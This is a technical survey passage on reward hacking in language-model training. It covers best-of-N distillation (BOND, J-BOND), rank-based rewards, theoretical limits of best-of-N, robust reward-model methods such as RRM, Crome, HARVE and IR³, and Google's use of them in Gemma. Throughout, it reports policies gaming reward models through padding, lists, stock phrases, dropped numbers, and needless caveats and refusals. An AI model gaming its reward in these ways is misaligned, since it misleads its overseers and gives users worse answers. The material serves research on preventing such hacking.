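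On XSum, the researchers replaced the anchor every 1,000 steps and compared this with training toward a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16. The reward score kept rising with the moving anchor but levelled off with a fixed N, sooner when N was smaller. At the same KL, both approaches reached about the same log quantile, so the moving anchor mainly let the policy move further along the same trade-off between KL and log quantile.

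J-BOND is the version Sessa and colleagues designed for larger models. At each step, it draws one response per prompt from the policy and two from the anchor. The forward part trains the policy to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses. The backward part gives the policy's own response a reward of −log 16 (about −2.77) if it scores below both of the anchor's responses, and 0 otherwise.

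The constant −2.77 makes the average reward match the true log quantile for a median response. A response at quantile q scores below both anchor responses with probability (1 − q)², so its average reward is −2.77 × (1 − q)². At the median this is −0.69, which equals log 0.5. At q = 0.9 it is −0.03, compared with −0.11 for the true log quantile, so J-BOND's reward is even flatter near the top.

After each step, the anchor's parameters also shift a small fraction η of the way toward the policy's. With η = 0.02, this is roughly as fast as replacing the anchor with the policy every 50 steps. An optional extra penalty keeps the policy close to the anchor.

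### What the Gemma experiments measured

Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND on conversational prompts with Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. With the 7-billion model, the continuously moving anchor gave the same rise in reward score as one replaced every 50 steps, but at a much lower KL. With the 2-billion model, they tried η at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and higher values raised the score faster. They tried the extra penalty at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and a higher penalty slowed the policy's drift and gave a better score at a given KL.

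The main comparison was between J-BOND and REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on raw scores with KL penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. REINFORCE was sensitive to the size of the penalty, and a high penalty limited its score. J-BOND's score rose throughout training while its KL grew steadily, and it scored higher at a given KL than any of the four REINFORCE runs.

These results show that J-BOND optimizes efficiently, but they can't show whether it resists hacking, because the score, the quantile and the best-of-N distribution all come from the reward model used in training. A policy that exploited that model's errors would produce the same rising curves. Ramé and colleagues checked WARM's policies with a separate control model, but the BOND experiments have no such check during training. The XSum results should be read with particular caution, because Eisenstein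 and colleagues found that policies trained on a similar consistency reward learned to leave out numbers.

Google also used J-BOND for some released Gemma models, one of which beat a Mistral model on safety and instruction following. But that comparison is between finished models from different companies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using ranks.

### A hack that ranks first

Suppose one kind of response exploits an error in the reward model and always ranks first, and the reference policy produces it once in 1,000 responses. Best-of-N returns this kind of response if it appears at least once in N draws, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N. Each round of perfectly distilling best-of-2 doubles N.

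| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent N | Equivalent KL penalty | Share of responses that are the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 64 | 0.016 | 6.2% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0039 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00098 | 64.1% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.00024 | 98.3% |

The hack is still rare after three rounds, but after ten it makes up most of the policy's output, even though the best-of-N formula gives a KL of less than 6 nats. An anchor updated about every 50 steps would go through ten rounds in about 500 steps if the policy fully caught up each time. In practice it probably doesn't, so J-BOND would take longer.

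Ranks still help when the reward model makes a large error. Suppose a hack scores 3 points more than the other responses, which all score about the same. Under reinforcement learning on raw scores with λ = 1/7, the best policy multiplies the odds of the hack by e²¹, or about 1.3 billion, and produces almost nothing else. Best-of-8 corresponds to the same penalty but multiplies the hack's probability by at most 8.

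When the reward model's error is small, best-of-N favors the hack more than raw scores do. If the hack scores only 0.01 points more than the other responses, raw scores raise its odds by 7%, but best-of-8 still makes it 8 times as common. Ranking ignores the size of the gap between scores, so it protects against extreme errors but exaggerates slight ones.

Many hacks are matters of degree, such as writing longer answers, and a fixed reference policy offers some protection against them. Once the policy's responses outrank everything the reference policy writes, log q reaches its maximum of zero, and extra length no longer increases the reward. Preference as Reward, the method Fu and colleagues propose, levels off for a similar reason. A moving anchor removes this protection, because the anchor's responses get longer too and the policy has to outdo them again.

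J-BOND's reward barely rises near the top of the ranking, which slightly weakens the incentive to hack. On average, a response that always ranks first gets a reward only 0.03 higher than one at the 90th percentile. But the other half of the training signal comes from imitating the higher-scoring of two anchor responses, so the model is trained to imitate a top-ranked hack whenever one appears among them.

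### Tests of rank-based rewards

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind and Google Research come closer to testing the conjecture. They also replace the raw score with its quantile among the reference policy's responses, a step they call calibration. They prove that calibration keeps the order of the scores and is unaffected by any change of scale. Rewarding the logarithm of the quantile gives BOND's objective, but they mostly reward the quantile itself or an exponential function of it.

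In one check, they scored 100 reference responses to each of 10 prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. A one-point higher score could raise a response's rank a lot on one prompt and only a little on another, so training a policy on raw scores puts more weight on some prompts than others for no good reason.

In the main experiments, the researchers estimated quantiles from 100 reference responses per prompt and trained PaLM 2 policies for helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Reddit summaries. A larger PaLM 2 reward model judged the results. On both dialogue tasks, training on the quantile gave higher win rates at a given KL divergence than BOND, raw-score reinforcement learning and the other methods tested. On summaries, it matched the best of those methods. This is evidence that training on ranks can improve both response quality and reward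 scores, though the judge was trained on the same preference datasets as the reward model and could share its errors. The judge's verdicts also matched human labels only 76% to 78% of the time.

In an appendix, Balashankar and colleagues directly tested whether calibration reduces hacking. They added "Sure" to the start of every preferred response in the helpfulness data, and a stock refusal to the preferred responses in the harmlessness data. They then measured accuracy with the phrases moved to the rejected responses, so that a reward model that had learned to rely on them would choose wrongly. The calibrated models stayed more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

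That result seems inconsistent with the paper's mathematics. Exact calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so it can't turn a wrong choice into a right one. The improvement must come from something else, such as how the researchers trained the calibrated models or counted ties, but the appendix doesn't explain it. The test also involves no policy, so it doesn't show what happens when training pushes a policy toward the reward model's errors.

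In *InfAlign*, Balashankar and colleagues find that if a developer plans to run best-of-4 on the trained policy, an exponential reward, such as exp(10q), works better than the quantile or its logarithm. It raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries over the best alternative. But this reward is steepest at the top, where BOND's log quantile is flattest. If that flatness protects against hacking, the exponential reward lacks that protection. Selecting again after training also increases the risk, since a hack that makes up 0.8% of a policy's responses would appear in about 3% of its best-of-4 answers.

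### When more samples make answers worse

A policy that perfectly imitates best-of-N inherits its errors, so recent work on best-of-N also applies to BOND. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that as N grows, average true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, or reverses direction once. They describe hacking as inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement. Which case occurs depends on how true quality varies with the reward model's ranking.

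Even a small error in the reward model can make best-of-N selection lower quality. Suppose that true quality equals q, the response's quantile under the reward model, for the bottom 95% of responses and is zero for the top 5%, all of which are hacks. The average quality under best-of-N is then N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1). It rises from 0.45 with a single response to 0.62 with N = 4, then drops to 0.39 with N = 16 and 0.04 with N = 64. Although this reward model ranks 95% of responses perfectly, quality improves for only two rounds of best-of-2, equivalent to N = 4, before it falls.

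Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case from 60,000 responses to one Reddit post by reversing the relation between score and quality among the top-scoring responses. They then used soft best-of-N, which picks a response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely, instead of always taking the top one. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, a well-chosen degree of randomness gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50 onward.

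They also tested small reward models trained on a gold model's labels, with 25% of the labels reversed in some runs. In runs where the reward model was always at odds with the gold model, the best choice was not to select at all. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the N or the degree of softness at which true quality peaks, but it needs a sample of true quality scores, for example from a stronger judge. It doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

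Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much the reward model's errors can cost. They let ε be the typical size of an error on the reference policy's responses (the root mean square), and let C, the coverage coefficient, measure how much more probable an ideal policy makes its responses than the reference policy does. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the quality lost by best-of-N compared with the ideal is at most about

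C/N + ε√N

Drawing more responses makes it more likely that the candidates include a good one, which shrinks C/N. It also makes it more likely that they include a badly overrated one, which the ε√N term reflects. In the rare-hack example, if the reward model overrates the hack by 1 point and makes no other errors, ε is √0.001, or about 0.03. The ε√N term is then 0.09 for N = 8 and 1.01 for N = 1,024, while the actual average overrating is 0.008 and 0.64. The bound is therefore far too pessimistic at N = 8 but roughly right at N = 1,024, when the hack is usually selected. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow like ε√N, so no sharper analysis could rule out that growth in general.

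Even with the ideal N, best-of-N can lose more than the best possible method. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the sum of the two terms reaches its minimum of around 0.22 at about N = 217. The smallest loss that any method can guarantee is on the order of ε√C, which is 0.04. Best-of-N gets close to that only under the stricter assumption that the reference policy gives a reasonable probability to every response of the ideal policy, rather than only on average.

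Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It multiplies each response's probability by

max(0, (score − c) / β)

where β sets the caution and c is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, whereas the weight under a KL penalty grows exponentially. For a given β and range of scores, there is a largest possible weight that doesn't depend on N. If that weight is 8, a hack with a probability of 0.001 never exceeds 0.8% of responses, whether the algorithm draws a hundred candidates or a million. BOND with a fixed N and a fixed reference policy has the same kind of cap, but each round with a moving anchor doubles it.

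Huang and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible order of loss and that its guarantee holds however large N becomes. On the GSM8K maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy didn't decline. The guarantee only sets a minimum quality, so quality that starts above the minimum can still fall. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which a developer doesn't know, so β has to be tuned.

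*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another form of pessimism, meant to avoid hacking without rejecting good responses that are slightly unfamiliar. This method was also tested on GSM8K, where its accuracy kept improving as N grew, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N again rose and then fell.

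## Can a reward model be trained to ignore length, format and other surface features?

Ensembles and merging can't remove an error that all the reward models share, such as a preference for longer answers. Google DeepMind researchers have tried to correct such errors by adding training pairs in which surface features no longer predict the label. The resulting reward models are more accurate, and one selects much shorter answers, but the tests involved only mild optimization. Another method, which its designers tested with reinforcement learning, leaves the errors in place and limits how much a policy can gain from them.

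### Borrowing answers from other prompts

*RRM*, short for robust reward model (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), begins with a diagram of what causes a preference label. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal, which is how much better one response meets the prompt's needs. The responses alone determine an artifact, which covers anything a reader could notice without seeing the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening. An arrow runs from the contextual signal to the label, but a good reward model should have no arrow from the artifact to the label.

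Ordinary preference data can't always show whether length itself affects the preference labels. If the better response is usually also the longer one, quality and length explain the labels about equally well.

The remedy is to add responses from other prompts to the training data. A response written for the prompt is always labeled better than one taken from another prompt, and two responses taken from other prompts are labeled a tie.

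| Prompt | Responses compared | Label |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 40 words on Canberra, 15 words on Canberra | The longer one wins |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 40 words on Canberra, 300 words on vaccines | The shorter one wins |
| How do vaccines work? | 40 words on Canberra, 300 words on vaccines | The longer one wins |
| How do I boil an egg? | 40 words on Canberra, 300 words on vaccines | Tie |

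The last three rows compare the same two responses, so the difference in length is always 260 words, but the label changes each time. A fixed bonus per word can't predict these labels, so the network has to use the prompt.

Each original pair yields 14 new ones. Eight compare one of the prompt's own two responses with one of four borrowed responses, and six are ties between borrowed responses. In Liu and colleagues' data, the longer response won about 60% of the original pairs. The longer response should win about half of the eight new pairs that have a winner, which brings the overall share down to about 51%. The researchers then scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, in which the preferred responses were slightly shorter on average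 than the rejected ones.

Sparrow's designers had already used random responses as distractors. Liu and colleagues do this on a much larger scale, add the ties, and measure the effect on surface features. Their reward model, built on Google's Gemma-2-9B, reads both responses together and returns the probability that the first is better. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one response is known to be better, its accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 80.6% for a model trained on the original data. The gain came from safety questions and difficult chat questions, and accuracy on the difficult chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

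The effect on selected responses was larger. Liu and colleagues used each reward model for best-of-N sampling from Gemma-2-9B, and a judge compared the selected responses with GPT-4's answers. The win rates in the table are adjusted for length.

| Reward model | N | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Ordinary | 64 | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| RRM | 8 | 47.7% | 1,770 |
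| RRM | 64 | 62.8% | 1,770 |

Raising N from 8 to 64 improved the win rate by 15 points with RRM but by less than 4 with the ordinary model. Without the length adjustment, RRM also had the higher win rate at N = 64, 63.0% versus 57.6%.

The researchers also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They trained both kinds of reward model on this data, then added the same phrase to some of the candidates in best-of-N sampling. RRM selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. RRM's training did not require anyone to identify the phrase, which is its main advantage over methods aimed at a single feature. One such method, ODIN, learns separate scores for length and quality. Policies trained with RRM had a higher length-adjusted win rate than policies trained with ODIN (52.5% against 48.3%),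 although ODIN did marginally better on a second benchmark, MT-Bench.

The ties seem to matter little. Without them, the length-adjusted win rate fell by less than a point and the MT-Bench score rose slightly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which adds adversarial examples to a reward model's training data, gives some independent support for RRM, since comparisons with responses from other prompts were also effective in its experiments.

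Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the added pairs remove the arrow from artifact to label, but the proof covers only features that have nothing to do with the prompt. Consider a reward model that uses this formula:

score = relevance × (5 + 0.01 × number of words)

where relevance is 1 for a response to the prompt and 0 for a borrowed one. Every on-topic response beats every borrowed one, and borrowed responses tie at zero, so the formula fits all the new pairs. It still pays for each extra word in an on-topic response, and a policy under training writes mostly on-topic responses. The shorter answers in the experiments suggest that real networks don't learn this formula exactly, but the data don't rule it out.

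RRM also can't correct errors that depend on the prompt, such as flattery. A reader can't tell that a response agrees with the user's opinion without knowing that opinion. Liu and colleagues tested only up to best-of-64, about 3.2 nats of KL, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs. They ran no reinforcement learning in which the policy could keep searching for new weaknesses.

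### Changing one quality at a time

Borrowed responses are easy to reject, so a reward model can learn to reject them without learning to tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that creates harder pairs. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed it with collaborators at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

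For each question, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists the attributes a good answer should have, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. If the rewrite introduces a factual error, the reward model should score the original higher. The two answers share a topic and most of their wording, so the reward model can't identify the better one by relevance alone.

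Rewriting rarely changes only one thing. A clearer explanation may also be a longer one, and the new pair would then teach the reward model to favour length again. Crome therefore also shows the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The penalty for a tied pair, where Δ is the difference between the two scores, is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss on a pair labelled as a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. The designers don't have to list the surface features that the reward model should ignore, but they rely on the language model to identify what makes an answer good. If the language model omits an attribute, no training pairs will target it, and if it treats a more confident tone as better accuracy, the labels will include that error.

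Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM, Crome and an ordinary reward model on the same preference data. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for the versions built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two responses directly.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
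| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

RRM lowered safety accuracy and raised reasoning accuracy here, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found with other training data. Safety accuracy may have dropped because of RRM's rule that an on-topic response always beats one borrowed from another prompt. Under this rule, a harmful answer to a dangerous request beats a harmless but irrelevant one. Crome's lead over RRM was also smaller with other base models, only 1.1 points with Qwen2.5-7B.

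RewardBench measures accuracy on ordinary text, so the researchers also used reWordBench, which alters the text in ways that shouldn't change the ranking, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. Crome was more accurate than the other reward models on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration, but the changes still affected it. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower on the altered text than on the original, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM.

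Srivastava and colleagues also tried pairs that differ mainly in surface features. In one variant, a language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping its own style, and the two answers were labeled a tie. This variant did best on reWordBench, while labeling answers to an unrelated question as ties did best on RewardBench. The first result fits the weakness in RRM's pairs, because a tie between two on-topic answers directly penalizes a length bonus that applies only to on-topic answers. But the rewrites were imperfect, and labeling answers of different quality as a tie can teach the reward model to ignore that difference.

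In a best-of-N test, GPT-4 compared responses selected by Crome and by an ordinary reward model from the same number of candidates. With N = 4, it rated Crome's selection better on 28.1% of prompts and the ordinary model's on 13.9%. With N = 32, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Ties became less common, but Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties in both cases, so its advantage didn't grow with stronger selection. N = 32 corresponds to only about 2.5 nats of KL divergence, which is too little to show whether quality peaks later with Crome.

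A theorem in the paper suggests why targeted rewrites might work even with thousands of unknown surface features. In a simplified setting, one term in the error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100 features to 10,000 increases it by only about 40%. But the theorem assumes that changing a real quality never changes a surface feature. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that this does happen, which is partly why Crome labels some pairs of answers as ties under unrelated questions.

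### Reward models with deliberately different biases

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2024) builds an ensemble of reward models with deliberately different biases and uses it to improve DPO.

DPO needs no separate reward model, because it reads a reward off the policy itself:

implied reward = λ × log(policy probability / reference probability)

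DPO training raises the implied reward of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. Most pairs have only one label, and the formula fits that label best when the gap between the two rewards is infinite. The gap can grow even if the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.01, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.0001 and the rejected one to 0.00000001. The preferred response is now 10,000 times as likely as the rejected one, so the DPO loss has improved, but the policy produces the preferred response 100 times less often than before. The lost probability moves to other responses, which may include ones that appear nowhere in the data.

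Fisch and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model and then train the policy to match its score differences:

loss = [(r₁ − r₂) − (implied reward 1 − implied reward 2)]²

If the reward model scores the first response 2 points higher than the second, λ is 0.5, and both were equally likely at the start, the loss is lowest when the first is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the second. The target is now finite, so a single label can't push the policy without limit. However, the policy also learns to favor whatever the reward model overrates.

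The researchers replace the single reward model with a family of them. In principle, the policy should maximize its average improvement over the reference policy, as measured by whichever member rates that improvement lowest. If the family is too small, it may not contain a good reward model, and if it is too large, almost any change will score worse under some member, so the policy will stay where it started. In practice, each training step matches the policy to the member it already resembles most and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

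A family of reward models with different biases can stop a hack that an ordinary ensemble rewards. In the earlier example, five reward models added between 0.008 and 0.012 points per word, so all of them favoured an answer with 1,000 extra words. If the amounts per word instead ranged from −0.010 to 0.010, the same padding would reduce the lowest of the five scores by 10 points. But developers have to know which feature to vary to build such a family.

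Fisch and colleagues tested this on TL;DR summaries. They trained a reward model on human labels, treated its scores as the truth, and used it to relabel the data. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80%. For the family, they trained five reward models on subsets in which that share was 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%.

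When the longer summary was preferred in at most half of the training pairs, every method that trained the policy to match a reward model beat DPO, and matching a family of reward models generally worked best. The policy often matched the family member with the opposite bias to the training data. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60% of the pairs, matching a single reward model worked best. Using checkpoints from one training run as the family did not improve results, which fits the idea that the members need to have different biases.

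This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the family reduces length hacking. The model that supplied the true scores tends to score longer summaries higher, so the hard cases were those in which the training data favoured short ones. The family helped the policy recover from that bias, but it was less useful when the data exaggerated the value of length, which is the problem developers usually face.

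The gains were small on Anthropic's Helpfulness data with no added bias. A Gemini judge preferred the family-trained policy in 49.7% of comparisons and the DPO policy in 46.9%. All these policies learned from fixed sets of responses. Fisch and colleagues prove that matching a perfect reward model gives the same result as reinforcement learning if the training pairs cover every possible response. No real dataset does, so the method offers little protection on responses unlike those in the data.

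### Limiting what a hack can earn

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, leave the reward model unchanged and transform its scores before reinforcement learning. The researchers were at the University of Chicago, Google Research, Google DeepMind and Stanford. They choose a reference response for each prompt that is good enough, and define the reward as

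log σ(score − reference score)

By the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(score − reference score) is the probability that a rater would prefer the response to the reference response. Using the logarithm of this probability as the reward is practical because, with a KL penalty of 1, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward), which is then the probability that the response is good enough. The policy therefore behaves like the reference policy with its inadequate responses filtered out.

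| Lead over the reference response | Probability of beating it | Transformed reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | −3.05 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 95% | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 99.8% | −0.002 | 0.002 |

After the transformation, an extra point of raw score adds almost a full point for a poor response and almost nothing for a very good one. Suppose one response would beat the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and a KL penalty of 1, the policy increases the odds of the second relative to the first by a factor of 10. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. Lowering the penalty to 0.1 raises these factors to about 11 billion and 1.09. A reward model is unlikely to distinguish two such responses reliably, so with raw scores, noise can change the odds enormously.

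The transformation also changes how several rewards combine. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the sum of a transformed helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in both respects. This holds only if the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response. Suppose response A has a 90% chance of being good enough in each respect, while response B has a 45% chance in one and a 99% chance in the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum favours A, which is 1.8 times as likely as B to be good in both respects. In the sum that DeepMind used to train Sparrow, by contrast, a high preference score can make up for a broken rule.

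Wang and colleagues trained PaLM 2 policies by reinforcement learning at several KL penalties, using small T5 reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger T5 model trained on the same preference data and a prompted PaLM 2 model judged the responses. According to both judges, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL level. When the policy had to be both helpful and harmless, training on the sum of the raw rewards made it worse at high KL, while training on the sum of the transformed rewards gave far better results.

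The transformation also made two known hacks much rarer. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores wrote many more lists, while those trained on raw harmlessness scores kept telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Ensembles hadn't stopped the spread of lists, because every model in them rewarded lists. A reward model may still overrate lists after the transformation, but once a response is good enough, turning it into a list adds almost nothing to its reward.

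The limit is weaker for responses below the reference level, where the transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw score. If adding a list raises a bad response's raw score from 3 points below the reference to the reference level, the policy still gains 2.36 points of transformed reward. With a single reward model, the transformation doesn't affect best-of-N, because it doesn't change which response scores highest.

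Developers have to choose a reference score that counts as good enough, but they don't need to know which features the reward model overrates. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues based the reference on variations of a simple refusal to answer. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model and trained a predictor of the 85th-percentile score. Using the same reference score for every prompt gave worse results than raw scores, because a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero. If the reference is too low, training stops rewarding improvement too early, and if it is too high, the transformation has little effect.

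Of the four Google methods here, only this one was tested with reinforcement learning at a range of strengths. The tests included policies about 14 nats from the starting point, much farther than in the best-of-N experiments with RRM and Crome but less than the hundreds of nats in some of WARM's runs.

### Editing a known hack out of a trained reward model

When developers discover a new hack, they may not want to retrain the reward model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits only the model's final layer. The researchers are at Carnegie Mellon and other universities, not Google. That layer typically multiplies each number in the network's internal representation of a response by a weight and adds up the results. HARVE changes the weights so that a chosen kind of hack no longer raises the score.

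HARVE starts with pairs of a good answer and a hacked version of it, and keeps the pairs in which the reward model scores the hacked version higher. It averages the difference between the model's representations of the two answers to get a direction that represents the hack. It then removes the part of the final layer's weights that lies along that direction. If there are several hacks, it removes all their directions together.

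A toy network might represent each answer with two numbers, one for accuracy and one for confident tone, with weights of 2 and 1. If hacked answers differ from good ones only in tone, an edit of strength 1 changes the weights to 2 and 0. An edit of strength 1.25 changes them to 2 and −0.25, so a confident tone now lowers the score. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose strengths between 1.1 and 2.5 for the eight reward models they tested, so every edited model penalizes what it used to reward. A policy might then learn to exploit the opposite trait, for example by adding needless caveats.

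They measured the results on a new set of 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers, covering 13 kinds of hack, many of them in legal and compliance questions. The hacked answers in those fields were almost exactly as long as the good ones, so the test covers more than length bias. One common weakness was a preference for answers with the necessary caveats removed. A reward model with 3 billion parameters chose the good answer in only 21% of such pairs.

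HARVE raised accuracy on the targeted hacks by more than 20 points on average, and it outperformed fine-tuning on similar examples for all eight reward models. On the hacks it didn't target, accuracy rose for five models and fell by up to 1.9 points for three. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RM-Bench, rose for seven of the eight, but the researchers had used RM-Bench to choose the strength of each edit, so those gains may be somewhat overstated.

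The experiments also suggest that these hacks involve more than style. When Liu, Bo and colleagues removed only a direction associated with longer, more polished writing, accuracy on the targeted hacks fell by 0.8 points on average. Removing each hack's direction without its style component raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. A method that corrects only for length or polish would therefore miss much of the problem.

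HARVE can remove an error that every reward model in an ensemble shares, but only after someone has found it and collected examples. The researchers tested only how the edited models rank existing pairs, and didn't use them to train a policy.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that has already learned to hack and estimate the reward it learned to pursue. They train a network to pick out the policy's response from among several by the original model, and use the network's score as the estimate. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits that score into contributions from many features. The method flags a feature if its average contribution on known hacked responses is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, if a feature normally adds 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the method would flag it if it added 0.5 on average on the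 hacked responses.

The policy then trains further on a reward without the flagged features, or with a penalty on them. Beigi and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the reconstructed and original rewards. They also report that hacking fell, while the policy's other abilities dropped by no more than 3%. Their tests covered a synthetic reward, excessive length and needless refusals. Unlike HARVE, the method has some evidence from retrained policies. However, it needs examples of the hack, and it could miss a hack that is already common in the responses used to define what is normal.

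## Which of these methods does Google use in its released models?

Google has confirmed that it trained Gemma 3, part of its family of downloadable models, with versions of BOND, WARM and a related method called WARP. It discloses much less about Gemini, the larger models behind its own products. When Google describes Gemini's training, it mentions the kinds of reward and data it uses, but not how it makes a reward model robust. These descriptions also show a move toward rewards that a program can check or that a language model generates.

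### From Gemma 1 to Gemma 4

Google trained the first Gemma models with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model based on human preferences. According to the technical report, *Gemma* (2024), Google also used a high-capacity language model as an independent automatic rater, both to tune the training settings and to "mitigate reward hacking".

For the next version, Gemma 1.1, Google used J-BOND, the practical form of best-of-N distillation. Sessa and colleagues state that Google also fine-tuned RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 this way. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google says only that its reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one for Gemma 1.1. These statements suggest that Google also trained Gemma 2 with J-BOND or something close to it, but neither document confirms this.

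Google is more specific about Gemma 2's reward model, which was "an order of magnitude larger than the policy" and focused more on conversations with several turns. Taken literally, the reward model for the 27-billion-parameter policy would have had about 270 billion parameters, though Google doesn't give the number. In the WARM experiments, the reward model was smaller than the policy. A larger reward model is a plausible defence against hacking, since Gao and colleagues found that quality declined less steeply as the proxy reward model grew, but Google doesn't say that this was why it chose one.

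Google also averaged Gemma 2 models from training runs with different settings, citing a 2024 paper by Ramé and colleagues. The averaged models were policies, so this step resembles WARP more than WARM.

WARP, short for weight averaged rewarded policies (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), merges language models trained on the same reward model. It averages parameters at three stages. During each reinforcement learning run, the KL penalty measures the policy's distance from a moving average of its own parameters instead of from a fixed reference policy. After several separate runs, WARP merges the resulting policies by spherical interpolation, which averages the directions in which the parameters moved but preserves the size of the movement. If two runs move equally far at right angles, a plain average keeps only 71% of that distance. WARP then moves the merged policy part of the way back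 toward the starting model, which gives up some reward for a lower KL, and can use the result to start another round. In experiments with Gemma policies, this produced higher rewards at the same KL. But WARP doesn't correct the reward model, so a hack that all the policies learn will probably survive the merging.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) contains the clearest statement about all three methods. Google based the model's reinforcement learning on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP. The sources of reward included weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and the correct answers to maths problems. The methods can work together, because WARM supplies the scores, BOND determines how the policy learns from them, and WARP merges the policies afterwards. Google doesn't explain what it improved, how many reward models it merged, or how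 much weight it gave each kind of reward.

The evidence for Gemma 4 is also indirect. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's post-training, meaning everything after the initial training on large amounts of data, as similar to Gemma 3's. The main difference it mentions is a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The report doesn't name BOND, WARM, WARP or any reward model. Ramé, WARM's lead author, and Sessa, BOND's lead author, are both core contributors to the report, which makes it more likely that Google still uses some version of their methods. In a separate summary of Gemma 4's training data, Google lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data. Google could have used the preference data to train a reward model or, as in DPO, to train the policy directly.

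Google's descriptions of post-training for these models don't mention prediction ensembles, Sparrow's rule-conditioned reward model, or reward models trained with borrowed or rewritten answers. Google may still use them. The list of rewards for Gemma 3, for example, begins with "This includes", so there may have been others.

### No evidence yet that the methods prevented hacking in Gemma

To find out whether WARM reduced hacking in Gemma 3, Google would have to train the model again with a single reward model, keep everything else the same, and compare the two policies with an independent judge throughout training. Google has published comparisons of this kind, called ablations, for Gemma, but on other questions. For *Gemma 2*, it compared a small model trained from scratch with one trained to imitate a larger model's predictions. The first averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks and the second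 67.7. The other Gemma 2 ablations concern network design and sensitivity to formatting. Gemma 3's ablations cover architecture and vision, and the Gemma 4 report has no ablation of post-training.

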